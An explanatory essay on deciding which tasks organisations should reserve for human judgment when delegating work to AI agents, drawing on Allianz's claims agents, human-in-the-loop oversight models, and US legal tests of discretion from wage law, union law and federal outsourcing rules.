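# Deciding which tasks need human judgment before delegating them to AI agents

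## What a delegation threshold is, and why the law has tests for judgment

A delegation threshold is the part of an oversight policy that separates what an AI agent may decide alone from what a person must decide. Any organisation that hands work to AI agents needs one. An insurance company that lets an agent handle customer claims, for example, has to write down which decisions stay with its staff. Courts and regulators have long had to define "independent judgment" for other reasons, such as overtime pay and professional licensing, and organisations can start from these definitions.

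In July 2025 the German insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to process claims under 500 Australian dollars for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* gives the example of Laura, a customer in Adelaide who loses $250 worth of food in a 20-hour outage and files a claim online. Seven AI agents handle the claim. A planner agent starts the process and a cyber agent oversees data security. One agent checks that Laura's policy covers spoiled food, another looks for a weather event that matches the claim, a third looks for signs of fraud and a fourth works out the payment. An audit agent summarizes the others' decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," says Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services. The employee's review comes less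 than five minutes after Laura files.

Allianz uses a different threshold for its German pet insurance claims. Its *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of them were processed fully automatically in 2025. Software reads the invoice, compares it with the policy data and sends the case to a human expert if the result is uncertain. The same account also describes the Australian food claims, this time emphasizing the safeguard that experienced claims handlers take over any claim that might be rejected.

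So Allianz has given three answers to when a person must decide: before every payment, whenever the software is unsure, and before the company refuses a customer. The two Australian rules, on payments and refusals, can coexist, since one employee could approve payments while a more senior one handles refusals. But the check on payments mostly protects the company's money, while the check on refusals protects the customer. Complexity doesn't explain why the Australian and German rules differ, because Allianz presents both kinds of claim as simple.

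A threshold can also be set at the wrong point in a process. The US insurer Travelers has an AI assistant that takes phone calls from customers with damaged cars and guides them through submitting a claim. According to Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026), the company says the assistant can also help callers decide whether to file. A caller who decides against filing never reaches an employee with the power to pay, so a threshold that covered only payments and refusals would miss that conversation.

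### Agents, delegation and discretion

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and uses tools to act, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Nemo's agents look up policies and weather records and pass their results to one another.

Delegation means giving another person or system authority to carry out a task or make a decision on one's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegating a task from splitting it into parts, because delegating also assigns responsibility and authority, and so involves accountability for the outcome. Accountability here means having to answer for an outcome, with possible adverse consequences if it goes wrong. Allianz's practice differs from the paper's definition. Janssen says a claims professional always has ultimate responsibility for a Nemo claim, so the agents have authority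 to do most of the work while a person remains accountable for it. When people set thresholds, one thing they disagree about is whether authority and accountability can be separated this cleanly.

Tomašev and colleagues also point out that an AI agent can delegate to another AI agent, as Nemo's planner does. A policy that covers only the first handover, from employee to agent, leaves the later ones unregulated.

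A task is routine, or "ministerial" as lawyers often call it, when its correct outcome follows from rules, instructions or an obvious single choice. Discretion is room to choose between two or more permissible courses of action. Confirming Laura's cover is routine if her policy was in force and covers spoilage from severe weather, and the records show a storm and an outage at her address. But suppose the power failed a day after the storm, when a repair crew switched off a damaged line. A claims handler could reasonably attribute the loss to either the severe weather or the repair. If the policy wording allows both readings and the company has no instruction on the point, the handler has discretion.

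In the legal tests, a person exercises independent judgment by weighing alternatives and making a choice that is more than routine and free of controlling instructions. Discretion, by contrast, is a property of the task. If a handler has full freedom to decide the repair-crew case but approves it without thinking, the task involved discretion but the handler didn't exercise independent judgment.

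### Three forms of human oversight

Once an organisation has decided that people should stay involved, it still has to say how. The European Commission names three approaches in its 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and most later writing on the subject uses the same terms:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** a person approves each decision before it takes effect.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in.
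- **Human-in-command:** people set the system's aims and decide whether and where to use it at all.

*Principles into Practice*, which deals with military uses of AI, describes a pilot "in the loop" who uses an AI system to identify a target, then decides whether to engage and explicitly authorises each stage. A person "on the loop" supervises the system and can override it, but does not control it in real time.

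Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, take their examples from clinical trials. When software screens candidates for a trial, a researcher in the loop reviews its selections against each patient's health and medical history. When software processes reports of non-serious side effects, a person on the loop handles only the cases it flags, such as those with an uncertain cause. Approving every case takes time, and Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that the delay can do harm in an emergency. Monitoring is faster, but Tomašev and colleagues, borrowing a question from the study of management, ask how many agents one expert can oversee before fatigue sets in and errors rise.

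Researchers and organisations use these labels inconsistently. Kandikatla and Radeljić's example of human-in-command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a trial, which is very hard to distinguish from human-in-the-loop. *Human Agency and Oversight*, a guide to the European requirements, describes human-in-the-loop as a capability for human intervention, but a person can have that capability and never use it. Allianz promises "human-in-the-loop oversight" in its principles and explains it as designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene. By the usual definitions that is human-on-the-loop, and only that reading allows half of the German pet claims to go through with no employee deciding them. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, trace the history of these terms and examine the assumptions behind them. An organisation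 drafting a policy is safer stating what the person does (approves, monitors or sets aims) and when.

The three forms describe what people do on either side of the threshold, but they don't determine where it lies. A single company can use all three. At Allianz, a person is in the loop for Nemo's payments, people are on the loop for German pet claims, and management is in command when it rules out certain uses altogether, including systems that read employees' emotions at work.

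### Why "a machine cannot do it" no longer draws the line

Organisations could once leave much of this unwritten because software could not do the work. That has changed quickly. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Estimated success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

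METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the same change with a measure it calls a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, such as half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's finding that models continue to improve exponentially on some capabilities but remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. METR does rate newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, though, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

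A threshold based on what agents cannot do would therefore need redrawing every few months, and separately for each kind of task. It would also leave out the reason Allianz gives for its own rule. Nemo's payout agent already calculates what Laura should receive, but the company keeps an employee at the end of the process for the sake of trust, fairness and empathy, which would still matter if the software improved. Ability matters too, since an agent that fails half the time is a poor choice for almost anything important, but it determines only whether a task can be delegated.

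"Judgment" also means something different in these evaluations than it does in the law. METR finds models weak on open-ended tasks, where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. The legal tests mostly concern whether the person doing the work had a real choice to make. A task can have one of these properties without the other. For example, two readings of an insurance policy may both be permissible, and an agent may be able to pick one and give sound reasons for it.

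### What the legal tests were for

Lawmakers used judgment to classify people or work for practical purposes because it seemed to track what they cared about. US wage law entitles most employees to overtime pay, but some salaried staff whose work involves discretion and independent judgment are "exempt employees", whom the employer need not pay overtime because of their salary and the kind of work they do. US labour law protects employees who form a union but excludes supervisors, on the theory that an employer is entitled to the loyalty of those who direct others on its behalf. Judgment helps to distinguish a real supervisor from a worker who merely passes on orders.

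Professional licensing exists because patients and clients often cannot assess the quality of a diagnosis or a structural design, so the state reserves such work for people who have shown their competence. Rules on government outsourcing determine what public bodies may contract out and what their own officials must do, so that public power stays with people who answer to the public. Data-protection law protects the people affected by a decision. It includes a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, which *Human Agency and Oversight* treats as central to personal autonomy. The rules around that right determine when someone can contest such a decision.

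These tests identify tasks that involve discretion, but nobody wrote them to determine which tasks are safe to delegate to a machine. Suppose a home insurance policy with no grace period lapsed at midnight and the house burned down an hour later. Refusing the claim is routine because the rule leaves no choice, but the refusal may still ruin the customer. Wording a sympathetic letter to the same customer involves a great deal of choice, with much less at stake. An organisation that treated a test of discretion as a test of safety would delegate the refusal to the agent and keep the letter for a person.

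The purpose of a test can also affect how courts define its terms. When a court reads "independent judgment" broadly, more employees lose overtime pay in wage cases, and more lose the protection of labor law in union cases. A judge may read the phrase narrowly out of concern for pay or bargaining rights, even though the work is the same under either reading. A definition borrowed from these cases for an AI policy may therefore reflect those concerns as well as the nature of the work.

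There are still good reasons to borrow the legal definitions. Phrases such as "important decisions" or "sensitive cases" are easy to put into a policy but give an employee little help with an actual claim. The legal definitions have been tested in disputes where each side had money or rights at stake and a motive to find weak points in the wording. Courts and agencies have had to explain why some jobs and functions involved judgment and others did not.

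### Workers, tasks and single decisions

Before applying any of these tests to an agent, an organisation has to know what the test classifies. Wage and union law classify a worker, for example a claims handler as exempt or as a supervisor. Licensing and outsourcing rules mostly classify a task or function, such as diagnosing illness, whoever performs it. The right against solely automated decisions applies to a single decision, such as refusing one customer's application.

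A job's classification does not carry over to each of its tasks, nor a task's classification to each decision within it. A senior claims handler may count as someone who exercises independent judgment and still spend most of the day on checks that a rulebook fully determines. It would be wrong to conclude that people must do all of the handler's work, or to give an agent the whole job because most of its hours are routine. Similarly, food-spoilage claims are routine as a class, but the one in the repair-crew case is not.

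Most delegation thresholds classify tasks, because an organisation has to write them before it knows which cases will arrive. It also needs a second rule, applied to each decision, to catch unusual cases. Allianz, for example, sends uncertain claims in Germany to people. Such a rule depends on the software reporting low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models are prone to overconfidence even when they have the facts wrong.

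### Four views of where the line should lie

Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. They include how severe the consequences of failure are, whether anyone can undo the result (drafting an email is reversible but sending it is not), how hard the result is to check, and how much success depends on preference. An organisation could base a threshold on almost any of them. The legal tests and the writing on AI oversight support four main views, and each would explain Nemo differently.

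One view sets the threshold by how much choice a task leaves open, so agents may confirm Laura's cover, but a person handles any claim that the rules do not settle. A second view sets it by expected harm, meaning how likely a mistake is and how much damage it would do. On that view, Nemo is acceptable because of its $500 limit. A third view is that an organisation may delegate any task if a person independently reviews the result, so whether Nemo is acceptable depends on how closely the employee examines the audit agent's summary. The last view sets the threshold by who must answer for the outcome, so a claims professional would still make the payment decision even if the agents never made a mistake.

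## First view: people should keep tasks that leave a real choice, as in US wage and labour law

When a rule fixes the answer to a question, it matters little who applies the rule. An agent that checks whether Laura's policy was in force on the day of the storm should get the same result as a claims handler, so delegating this check transfers only work. In the repair-crew case, the policy allows two readings, so a company that gives the claim to an agent also gives it the power to decide whether the customer gets paid.

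People who favour a threshold based on discretion would therefore let agents do what the rules already settle and keep the rest for people. Their case is stronger when one agent handles many claims. A human handler who prefers the stricter of two permissible readings of a policy affects only their own claims, and a colleague may prefer the other reading. An agent that takes the stricter reading is likely to apply it to every similar claim, which gives the company a new rule that no manager considered. Anyone with a copy of the policy can prove that an agent misread its dates, but a search for errors will not find this new rule, because the stricter reading is permissible.

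This kind of threshold should also last longer than one based on ability, because a better model does not change whether a policy leaves a choice open. An organisation can often tell whether a policy does so by reading its own rules before any claims arrive. US wage law and labour law both contain detailed tests of whether a worker has such a choice.

### The overtime test, step by step

Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the US wage law of 1938, overtime begins after 40 hours in a week. Office staff fall under the Act's "administrative exemption" if they meet three conditions. They must earn a salary of at least $684 a week, a threshold the Labor Department formally restored in May 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *FLSA Litigation and Regulatory Update* (2026). Their main work must relate to running a business, either their employer's or a customer's. Their primary duty must also include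 exercising discretion and independent judgment on matters of significance, a condition the department defines in *Discretion and independent judgment*, section 541.202 of title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Under the definition, an employee generally has to compare and evaluate possible courses of conduct before acting or deciding, which is impossible when only one course is open.

The employee also needs authority to choose without immediate direction or supervision, though that authority need not be final. The regulation gives the examples of a credit manager whose policies go to senior officials for approval and a management consultant whose plan for reorganising a business goes to superiors before the client sees it. Both exercise independent judgment, even if their superiors sometimes change or reject what they propose. An organisation that followed this rule could not make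 a task suitable for delegation by calling the agent's output a recommendation. An agent that weighed a doubtful claim and advised refusal would be doing the part of the work that the regulation counts as judgment, even if an employee made the final decision.

"Matters of significance" refers to how important or consequential the work is. Under a threshold modelled on the full overtime test, an agent could therefore write the sympathetic letter to a customer whose claim was refused.

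Whether a job meets the test depends on all the facts, and the regulation lists ten factors to consider, without ruling out others. Two cover authority to commit the company, either by negotiating and binding it or in matters with a significant financial impact. Four cover influence, such as planning business objectives or giving management expert advice. Two cover disputes, including whether the employee represents the company in handling complaints. The other two cover whether the employee can shape or interpret policy, and whether the employee can waive it or deviate from it without prior approval.

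The authority to deviate is probably the most useful factor for delegation. Suppose an insurer requires customers to report a loss within 30 days, and one customer reports hers on day 31 because she was in hospital. Two handlers may work from the same manual, but only a handler who can accept the late claim without asking a manager has the authority to deviate from the rule. An organisation can write this factor into a policy for agents almost unchanged, by listing the exceptions an agent may grant and sending all other requests for exceptions to a person. It can also check compliance afterwards if it records who granted each exception.

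Courts apply these factors to employees' daily work. *Federal Court Denies FLSA's Administrative Exemption for Staffing Recruiters* (Shepherd, 2026) describes a February 2026 ruling in Pennsylvania on recruiters at an IT staffing firm, which Bloomberg Law's *Recruiters Score Wins in Overtime Lawsuit Against Staffing Firm* (2026) identifies as TEKsystems. The recruiters found, screened and recommended candidates, but account managers decided whom to put forward to clients. TEKsystems argued that evaluating candidates took independent judgment. The court agreed that the recruiters had some discretion in how they searched, but found that they had none over important matters. It gave authority to depart from policy without approval as one example of real discretion. As a separate reason to deny the exemption, the court held that recruiting was what the firm sold, not part of running it. Recommendations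 can count as independent judgment only if they concern important enough matters, and an employer may consider a matter more important than a court does.

A month earlier, a federal judge in Michigan ruled against a safety engineer who had sued a construction company for overtime, as Bloomberg Law's *Construction Company Nabs Early Win in Engineer’s Overtime Case* (2026) reports. The engineer's job of overseeing compliance with safety rules involved supervising other people's conduct, and the judge held that the engineer met every part of the test for exemption from overtime.

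#### Manuals, repetition and the messenger

Under the regulation, applying well-established techniques or specific standards from a manual does not count as judgment, even when it takes skill. Clerical work and recording data do not count either. An employee who only tabulates figures is not exempt, even with the title of "statistician".

Under a companion rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of manuals* (2011), employees can still be exempt if they consult manuals on technical, legal or financial matters so complex that only people with advanced knowledge can interpret them, because such manuals offer guidance in difficult or novel circumstances. Employees who simply apply set procedures "within closely prescribed limits" to find the correct response cannot. A tax adviser working from the tax code would probably belong in the first group, and a call-centre worker following a script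 in the second. For AI agents, the useful part of this distinction is how closely the procedure limits the answer. Advanced knowledge no longer separates people from software, since an agent can interpret a tax code too.

Mechanical and repetitive work does not qualify as independent judgment, but an employer with a large volume of business may have many people who do identical work and each exercise independent judgment. By the same reasoning, settling thousands of similar disputes does not by itself make an agent's work routine.

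The last exclusion is the most important for delegation. A messenger who carries large sums of money, or someone who operates very expensive equipment, does not exercise independent judgment on matters of significance, although carelessness could have serious consequences. An agent that sends $2 million to an account number chosen by the company's treasurer is in the messenger's position, so under a threshold based on discretion, it could make the transfer. This test lets an agent make trivial choices, but it does not reserve a task for a person merely because a mistake would have serious consequences, so there would have to be some other reason to have a second person check the transfer.

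### The union-law test: who is a supervisor?

In 1947 the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 covered supervisors, and Congress then amended the Act to exclude them from union protection. A Senate committee wanted to exclude people with "genuine management prerogatives", such as the right to hire and fire, but keep protecting "straw bosses" and lead workers with minor supervisory duties.

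Under the amended Act, a supervisor is someone who meets three conditions. First, the person must have authority to hire, fire, suspend, lay off, recall, promote, transfer, reward, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to settle their grievances. Any one of these twelve powers is enough, as is authority to effectively recommend such an action. Second, the person must hold the authority in the employer's interest. Third, using it must require independent judgment, beyond anything "merely routine or clerical".

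This definition is close to the distinction between transferring work and transferring power, because all twelve functions are powers over other people. A nurse who decides that a patient needs closer monitoring makes a professional judgment, but she becomes a supervisor only if she also assigns or responsibly directs someone else to do the monitoring.

#### Kentucky River: how much discretion, not what kind

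The Supreme Court examined the phrase "independent judgment" in *NLRB v. Kentucky River Community Care* (2001, reproduced on FindLaw). A union wanted to represent about 110 employees at a care facility in Pippa Passes, Kentucky. The employer objected to including six registered nurses, arguing that they were supervisors.

When no manager was on site, one of the nurses served as "building supervisor". The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which administers the Act, argued in its brief to the Court that the title meant little in practice. Management set the number of staff for each shift. If someone called in sick, the nurse could ask for a volunteer to stay on or phone people who lived nearby, but could not compel anyone to work. The nurses sometimes directed less skilled staff in caring for residents, but the Board argued that this took only "ordinary professional or technical judgment",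 which it did not count as independent.

Five of the nine justices rejected that argument. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Board could reasonably decide how much discretion a supervisor needs, but could not exclude a whole kind of judgment when the Act contains no such exclusion. On the Board's reading, even an important decision with few constraints would not count if it drew on professional training. The Board also applied its exclusion only to directing employees, although supervisors also use professional knowledge when they hire and promote. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens and three colleagues thought the Board had interpreted an ambiguous phrase sensibly, because the Act protects professional employees, and a broad definition of "supervisor" would leave many of them without that protection.

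The majority in *Kentucky River* looked at how much freedom a decision leaves, so by its reasoning an organisation cannot justify delegating a task to an agent merely by calling the decisions technical. An agent choosing between two ways of storing customer records may have as much freedom as a manager choosing between two job candidates.

#### Oakwood Healthcare: from controlled to free action

The Court left the Board to decide how much discretion was enough. The Board did so in a case about nurses at Oakwood Heritage Hospital in Taylor, Michigan. Many of the hospital's 181 registered nurses earned an extra $1.50 an hour for serving as "charge nurses", who oversee a unit for a shift and assign its staff to patients.

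The NLRB's *Oakwood Healthcare, Inc* (2006) begins with dictionary definitions. To exercise independent judgment, a person must at least act, or effectively recommend action, free of others' control, and must form an opinion by "discerning and comparing data". These conditions are necessary but not always sufficient, since a decision can meet both and still be routine. The Board described a spectrum with completely controlled actions at one end and completely free ones at the other. Independent judgment begins somewhere in between, and the Board did not give an exact point. It relied on examples instead:

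| A nurse's decision | Independent judgment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing a shift by a fixed nurse-to-patient ratio | No | The ratio determines the number of nurses |
| Assigning staff by seniority alone, as a union contract requires | No | The contract determines the choice |
| Giving a patient who relies on American Sign Language the only available nurse fluent in it | No | There is one obvious choice |
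| Assigning staff solely to equalise workloads | No | The nurse only has to estimate the amount of work |
| Matching nurses' skills to patients' conditions and needs | Yes | The nurse weighs individual needs against individual abilities |
| Recommending a job applicant | Probably | The nurse assesses experience, ability, attitude and references |
| Deciding when an emergency exists, or departing from the emergency policy | Yes, if the departure is material | The policy leaves the decision to the nurse |

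The sign-language example shows why the dictionary definitions are not enough. Nobody tells the charge nurse to make that assignment, and she compares what the patient needs with what her staff can do, but the decision is still routine because only one answer makes sense. If two nurses knew sign language, and the more experienced one was already looking after a very sick patient, the same comparison could require judgment because the charge nurse would have more than one reasonable option.

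In the emergency example, a hospital can prescribe every step staff must take and still leave the nurse to decide whether there is an emergency. An insurer might likewise have a strict procedure for suspicious claims that requires the agent to freeze payment, request documents and notify an investigator. If the agent also decides which claims are suspicious, it has considerable discretion, which an organisation would miss if it examined only the procedure.

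Under its test, the Board ruled that twelve charge nurses were supervisors. They held the role permanently, on every shift they worked, and assigned staff by weighing patients' conditions against nurses' skills. For example, a charge nurse would not give another seriously ill patient to a nurse monitoring a blood transfusion. The hospital's written policy on assignments listed factors such as the degree of illness and the competence of the staff, but it had no formula for combining them. Charge nurses also considered factors the policy left out, such as keeping patients with a nurse who already knew them. One member of the majority, Kirsanow, relied only on evidence that charge nurses matched special skills to medical needs, and not on these other considerations.

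The Board found that charge nurses in the emergency room were not supervisors, because they assigned staff to areas of the department in rotation, without considering anyone's skills or how ill the patients were. The hospital and the union had agreed that all charge nurses had the same authority, but the Board disagreed after looking at the evidence. Charge nurses doing much the same task could therefore use independent judgment in one unit and not in another, depending on how the unit organised the work.

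Another 112 nurses took turns as charge nurse, and the Board held that they were not supervisors either. To count as a supervisor, someone who supervises part of the time must do so regularly and for a substantial share of working hours. In earlier cases, 10 to 15% of working hours had been enough. These nurses' turns followed no set pattern or schedule, so the Board did not need to consider their share.

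Two of the five Board members dissented in part. They feared a new class of workers with neither real management power nor the right to unionise, and warned that this class might include most professionals. The majority answered that it would judge each case on its facts. It applied its new test in two other cases the same day and found that the lead workers and charge nurses were not supervisors.

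### Being accountable for other people's work

In 1947, Senator Ralph Flanders proposed adding the phrase "responsibly to direct" to the law because personnel departments were taking over hiring and discipline. A foreman might have lost those powers and still decide which job came next and who did it. Flanders wanted the law to treat such a person as a supervisor.

In *Oakwood*, the Board held that direction is "responsible" only if the person giving it is accountable for how others perform. The employer must have authorized that person to direct the work and to correct it, and the person must risk adverse consequences for failing to do so. Independent judgment is a separate requirement.

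Oakwood's charge nurses did not meet the standard for accountability. They could ask colleagues to check the trolley of emergency equipment, count the narcotics or compile statistics, but the hospital had no evidence that a charge nurse would face consequences if a colleague did these jobs badly. It had once disciplined a charge nurse for making unfair assignments, but the Board did not count this because she was answering for her own work, not a colleague's. The twelve permanent charge nurses qualified as supervisors only because of how they assigned staff.

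In *Guideline Memorandum Concerning Oakwood Healthcare, Inc*, the Board's general counsel, Meisburg (2007), told regional offices to look for consequences that were more than a formality. For instance, if an employer rates staff on how well they direct others, the rating must be able to affect their pay or conditions, and they must know this. Being accountable for a task does not give people a choice in how to do it. Meisburg gives the example of lead workers who tell a crew how to load trucks but use no independent judgment, because they follow a delivery schedule and a standard loading pattern.

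These rules concern people who direct other employees, so overseeing software would not make anyone a supervisor under the Act. They still provide a strict test of a company's claim that someone is "responsible" for an agent. The Board's standard would require that person to have the power to correct the agent's work and to face real consequences when the agent performed badly. Nemo's planner agent starts the work of other agents, but it would not meet this standard because it has no pay or job to lose.

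### What happens when the tests are applied to agents

An AI agent easily meets these tests as they are worded. It can compare courses of action, and it can form an evaluation by "discerning and comparing data". A coding agent does this when it chooses between two program designs, and a research agent does it when it chooses between two conflicting sources. Organisations use agents largely because of this ability. Ordinary software can already calculate a staffing ratio or apply a seniority list, so reserving every act of judgment for people would rule out much of what makes agents useful.

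Limiting the threshold to matters of significance would help, because a coding agent could then choose variable names but not how a hospital stores patient records. Most of the useful work lies between those extremes, however, and there the regulation gives factors to weigh but no cut-off.

Detailed instructions create the opposite problem. A decision is not independent when instructions dictate it, so an organisation can turn a task it reserved for people into a routine one by writing a rule. If the insurer instructed its agent to treat every power cut caused by a repair crew as unrelated to the storm, the agent could refuse all such claims without using judgment. Customers would be no better off than if the agent had chosen the stricter reading itself.

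A defender of the first view can accept this result. A manager chose between the readings once, when writing the rule, and other people can find the rule and challenge it. The agent only applies it. The company loses the chance to treat an unusual case differently, but it can keep some of that flexibility by having a person decide on exceptions.

This defence depends on the instructions being detailed enough to settle the answer, and many instructions to agents are not that detailed. A company might tell an agent to consider the customer's circumstances, the cost of the claim and the company's reputation. That resembles Oakwood's policy on assigning nurses, which listed relevant factors and left the charge nurse to weigh them. By the Board's reasoning, an agent with such instructions has discretion, however long they are. But the Board also noted that instructions can restrict a person's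 choices so much that no independent judgment remains, even if they don't dictate an action.

A broader reply to the worry that the tests would keep agents from doing anything useful is that, under both laws, authority matters as well as mental ability. A messenger who is good at investing is still a messenger if the employer has authorised only the delivery. Similarly, an agent may be able to weigh ten options without having permission to act on any of them. An organisation controls that permission, and can set a spending limit, list the policies that an agent may not waive, and require a person's approval before the agent commits the company to anything. The agent can then become more capable without any change in its authority.

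This reply makes the first view much more practical, but it has two weaknesses. First, recommendations count, so an agent whose proposals managers nearly always adopt may have a large share of the power even though the policy gives it none. Second, authority on paper may differ from authority in practice. Meisburg told the Board's regional offices that job titles and written descriptions do not prove that someone is a supervisor, and that the offices should establish what authority the person actually has. An organisation would need to examine its agents in the same way. A policy may forbid an agent to waive fees, but if the agent's account in the billing system lets it waive them and nobody checks, the policy alone does not keep that power with people.

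### Employees who only confirm what the AI produced

Since 2025, US employment lawyers have warned that staff who are exempt from overtime pay could become entitled to it if AI takes over the part of their work that justified the exemption. Zack Domb, a lawyer who represents workers, says in Bloomberg Law's *AI Boosts Chances White-Collar Jobs Are Eligible for Overtime* (2025) that he expects more lawsuits because "AI is quietly replacing the judgment that once justified exempt status". Brett Bartlett, who represents employers, expects such claims too, but thinks they may superficially treat AI as replacing employees' responsibilities when it only assists with them.

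K&L Gates' *Navigating FLSA Overtime Exemptions in AI-Integrated Positions* (2025) gives two examples of jobs changed by AI. In one, software allocates a team's work and recommends staffing levels, while the manager who used to do this mainly monitors the results. In the other, a laboratory scientist starts from an AI system's preliminary findings instead of the raw data. The scientist may still override the system when it misreads the signs of a rare disease, but the job could gradually become following a checklist. The law firm advises employers to check whether such roles still require real judgment on matters of significance, and whether the employee has actual authority to interpret or override the AI's output. In *Use of AI In Decision-Making May Jeopardize Employees’ FLSA Exempt Status* (2025), the law firm Thompson Coburn expects workers' lawyers to argue that employees who only review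 or approve AI suggestions no longer qualify for the administrative exemption.

Holland & Hart's *AI and the FLSA* points out that AI could also strengthen the case for exemption by taking over routine tasks and leaving employees more time for advice and difficult decisions. But the employee's work would have to change in a real and lasting way; higher productivity alone would not be enough.

The regulation gives the lawyers' warning some support, because an exempt employee's primary duty has to include exercising judgment. In union law, by contrast, Meisburg notes that having supervisory authority can be enough even if the person never uses it. An employee who could override an AI system but never considers doing so might therefore satisfy that part of the union test and still have trouble with the overtime test. Bartlett describes the federal overtime test as one of the employee's key value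 to the employer, with no fixed percentage of hours, whereas California expects exempt staff to spend more than half their time on exempt work. Someone who approves AI output for most of the week and handles a few very difficult cases might be exempt under federal law but not in California.

So far this is mostly a prediction, and much of it comes from law firms that advise employers on this risk. No court or Labor Department ruling appears to have decided whether confirming AI output costs an employee exempt status. Bloomberg Law found a "dearth" of cases on AI in August 2025, apart from a few about lawyers who review documents. In July 2026, Gibson Dunn still described the duties tests as the relevant inquiry, and the Labor Department's change to the exemption that year concerned salary. Law360's *Employment Authority* reports only that employers "may have to" pay more overtime because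 of AI. The TEKsystems ruling did not involve AI, but it suggests how a court might approach the question, since the judge looked beyond job descriptions to the recruiters' daily tasks.

The lawyers' argument also matters to an organisation that will never face an overtime claim. Suppose an insurer reserves repair-crew claims for its staff, but an agent studies each one and recommends an answer, which an employee approves within seconds. Only the agent has compared the two readings, so it has made the judgment the insurer meant to reserve for people, even though the insurer's policy still lists the task as theirs.

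## The first view in government: limits on contractors and automated decisions

US federal agencies had a version of this problem with contractors long before they had AI agents. An official could approve a consulting firm's price analysis without knowing enough to judge it, so the firm in effect made the decision. Agencies now consider the discretion a task involves, among other things, when deciding whether a private company may do it or a federal employee must. German law comes even closer to a threshold for delegating to AI, because it generally bars public authorities from fully automating decisions that leave them a choice.

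### What US agencies may not contract out

In 2009 President Barack Obama asked for clearer limits on government outsourcing. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy responded with *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011). More than 30,350 people and organisations commented on the draft, and about 30,000 of them sent the same form letter complaining of too much outsourcing.

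The policy letter uses an Act of Congress's definition of an inherently governmental function, which is one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees have to perform it. The definition covers discretion in applying the government's authority and value judgments in making its decisions, including decisions about money and entitlements. It normally excludes routine internal work, such as running the mail room or the cafeteria. It also normally excludes advice, whereas under the US overtime rules a recommendation can count as independent judgment.

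An agency first checks whether a statute or the letter's list of 24 examples names the function. The list includes awarding contracts, deciding agency policy and choosing whom to hire. If neither source names the function, the agency applies two tests, and meeting either one is enough to keep the work with federal employees.

Under one test, based on the nature of the function, contractors may not exercise the sovereign powers of the United States, however little choice the work involves. These powers include arresting someone, sentencing a person to prison and representing the country in an intergovernmental body. An officer with a warrant may have no say in whom to arrest, but must still work for the government. The procurement office admitted that this test may be of limited value, and some commenters thought examples would explain sovereign power better than any definition. A company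 has no sovereign powers, so it can more easily adopt the discretion test.

#### The discretion test as a procedure

The discretion test applies when a decision commits the government to a course of action. An agency can work through it by asking three questions:

1. Are there two or more courses of action?
2. Do existing policies, procedures or orders specify a range of acceptable decisions?
3. Does that guidance also provide for meaningful oversight of the decisions and, whenever necessary, final approval by an official?

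A contractor may use discretion only if the guidance sets a range of acceptable choices and provides for oversight. For example, federal employees must decide which government property to sell and on what terms, but an agency may let a contractor sell it at prices within a set range, such as $8,000 to $10,000 for a used truck. An insurer could similarly let an AI agent value a customer's spoiled food within 10% of the receipts, as long as someone oversaw the results.

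This is easier to apply than the spectrum in *Oakwood*, where the labour board didn't say exactly where independent judgment begins. It also helps with the worry that agents would be useless if people had to make every judgment. The procurement office accepts that contractors routinely use discretion in how they work, such as which techniques to use, whom to consult and how often to run a test. By the same reasoning, a coding agent could choose between two program designs if an official had decided the program's purpose.

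The office advises agencies to apply the test to individual tasks, because one function often contains several kinds of work. In hiring, federal employees must interview and select candidates, but a contractor may screen résumés under the agency's guidelines. Officials must approve responses to freedom-of-information requests, except routine responses that require no judgment about what to release.

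Sorting tasks this way is hard enough that the US health department built a neural network to help its procurement staff do it. According to Route Fifty's *AI makes the call on inherently governmental functions* (2019), the department's chief information officer said the trial system was right 86% of the time.

Some commenters proposed a different test that would keep a function in government if contractors could create serious risks and were hard to control. The office agreed that risk is one reason to reserve work for government, but it rejected the test because it expected similar results and more confusion. For AI agents, the results would probably differ. An agent that wires money to an account chosen by someone else has no discretion, but it may be both risky and hard to control.

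#### When a draft pre-empts the decision

The policy letter limits even contractors who only advise. A contractor's involvement must not be so extensive, or its work so close to the agency's final product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. An official may approve a price memorandum that a contractor drafted, but the approval cannot be a "rubber stamp". The office uses that phrase for cases where the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot evaluate the draft independently or consider alternatives to it, so an approval could be a rubber stamp even if the official spent a week on the draft.

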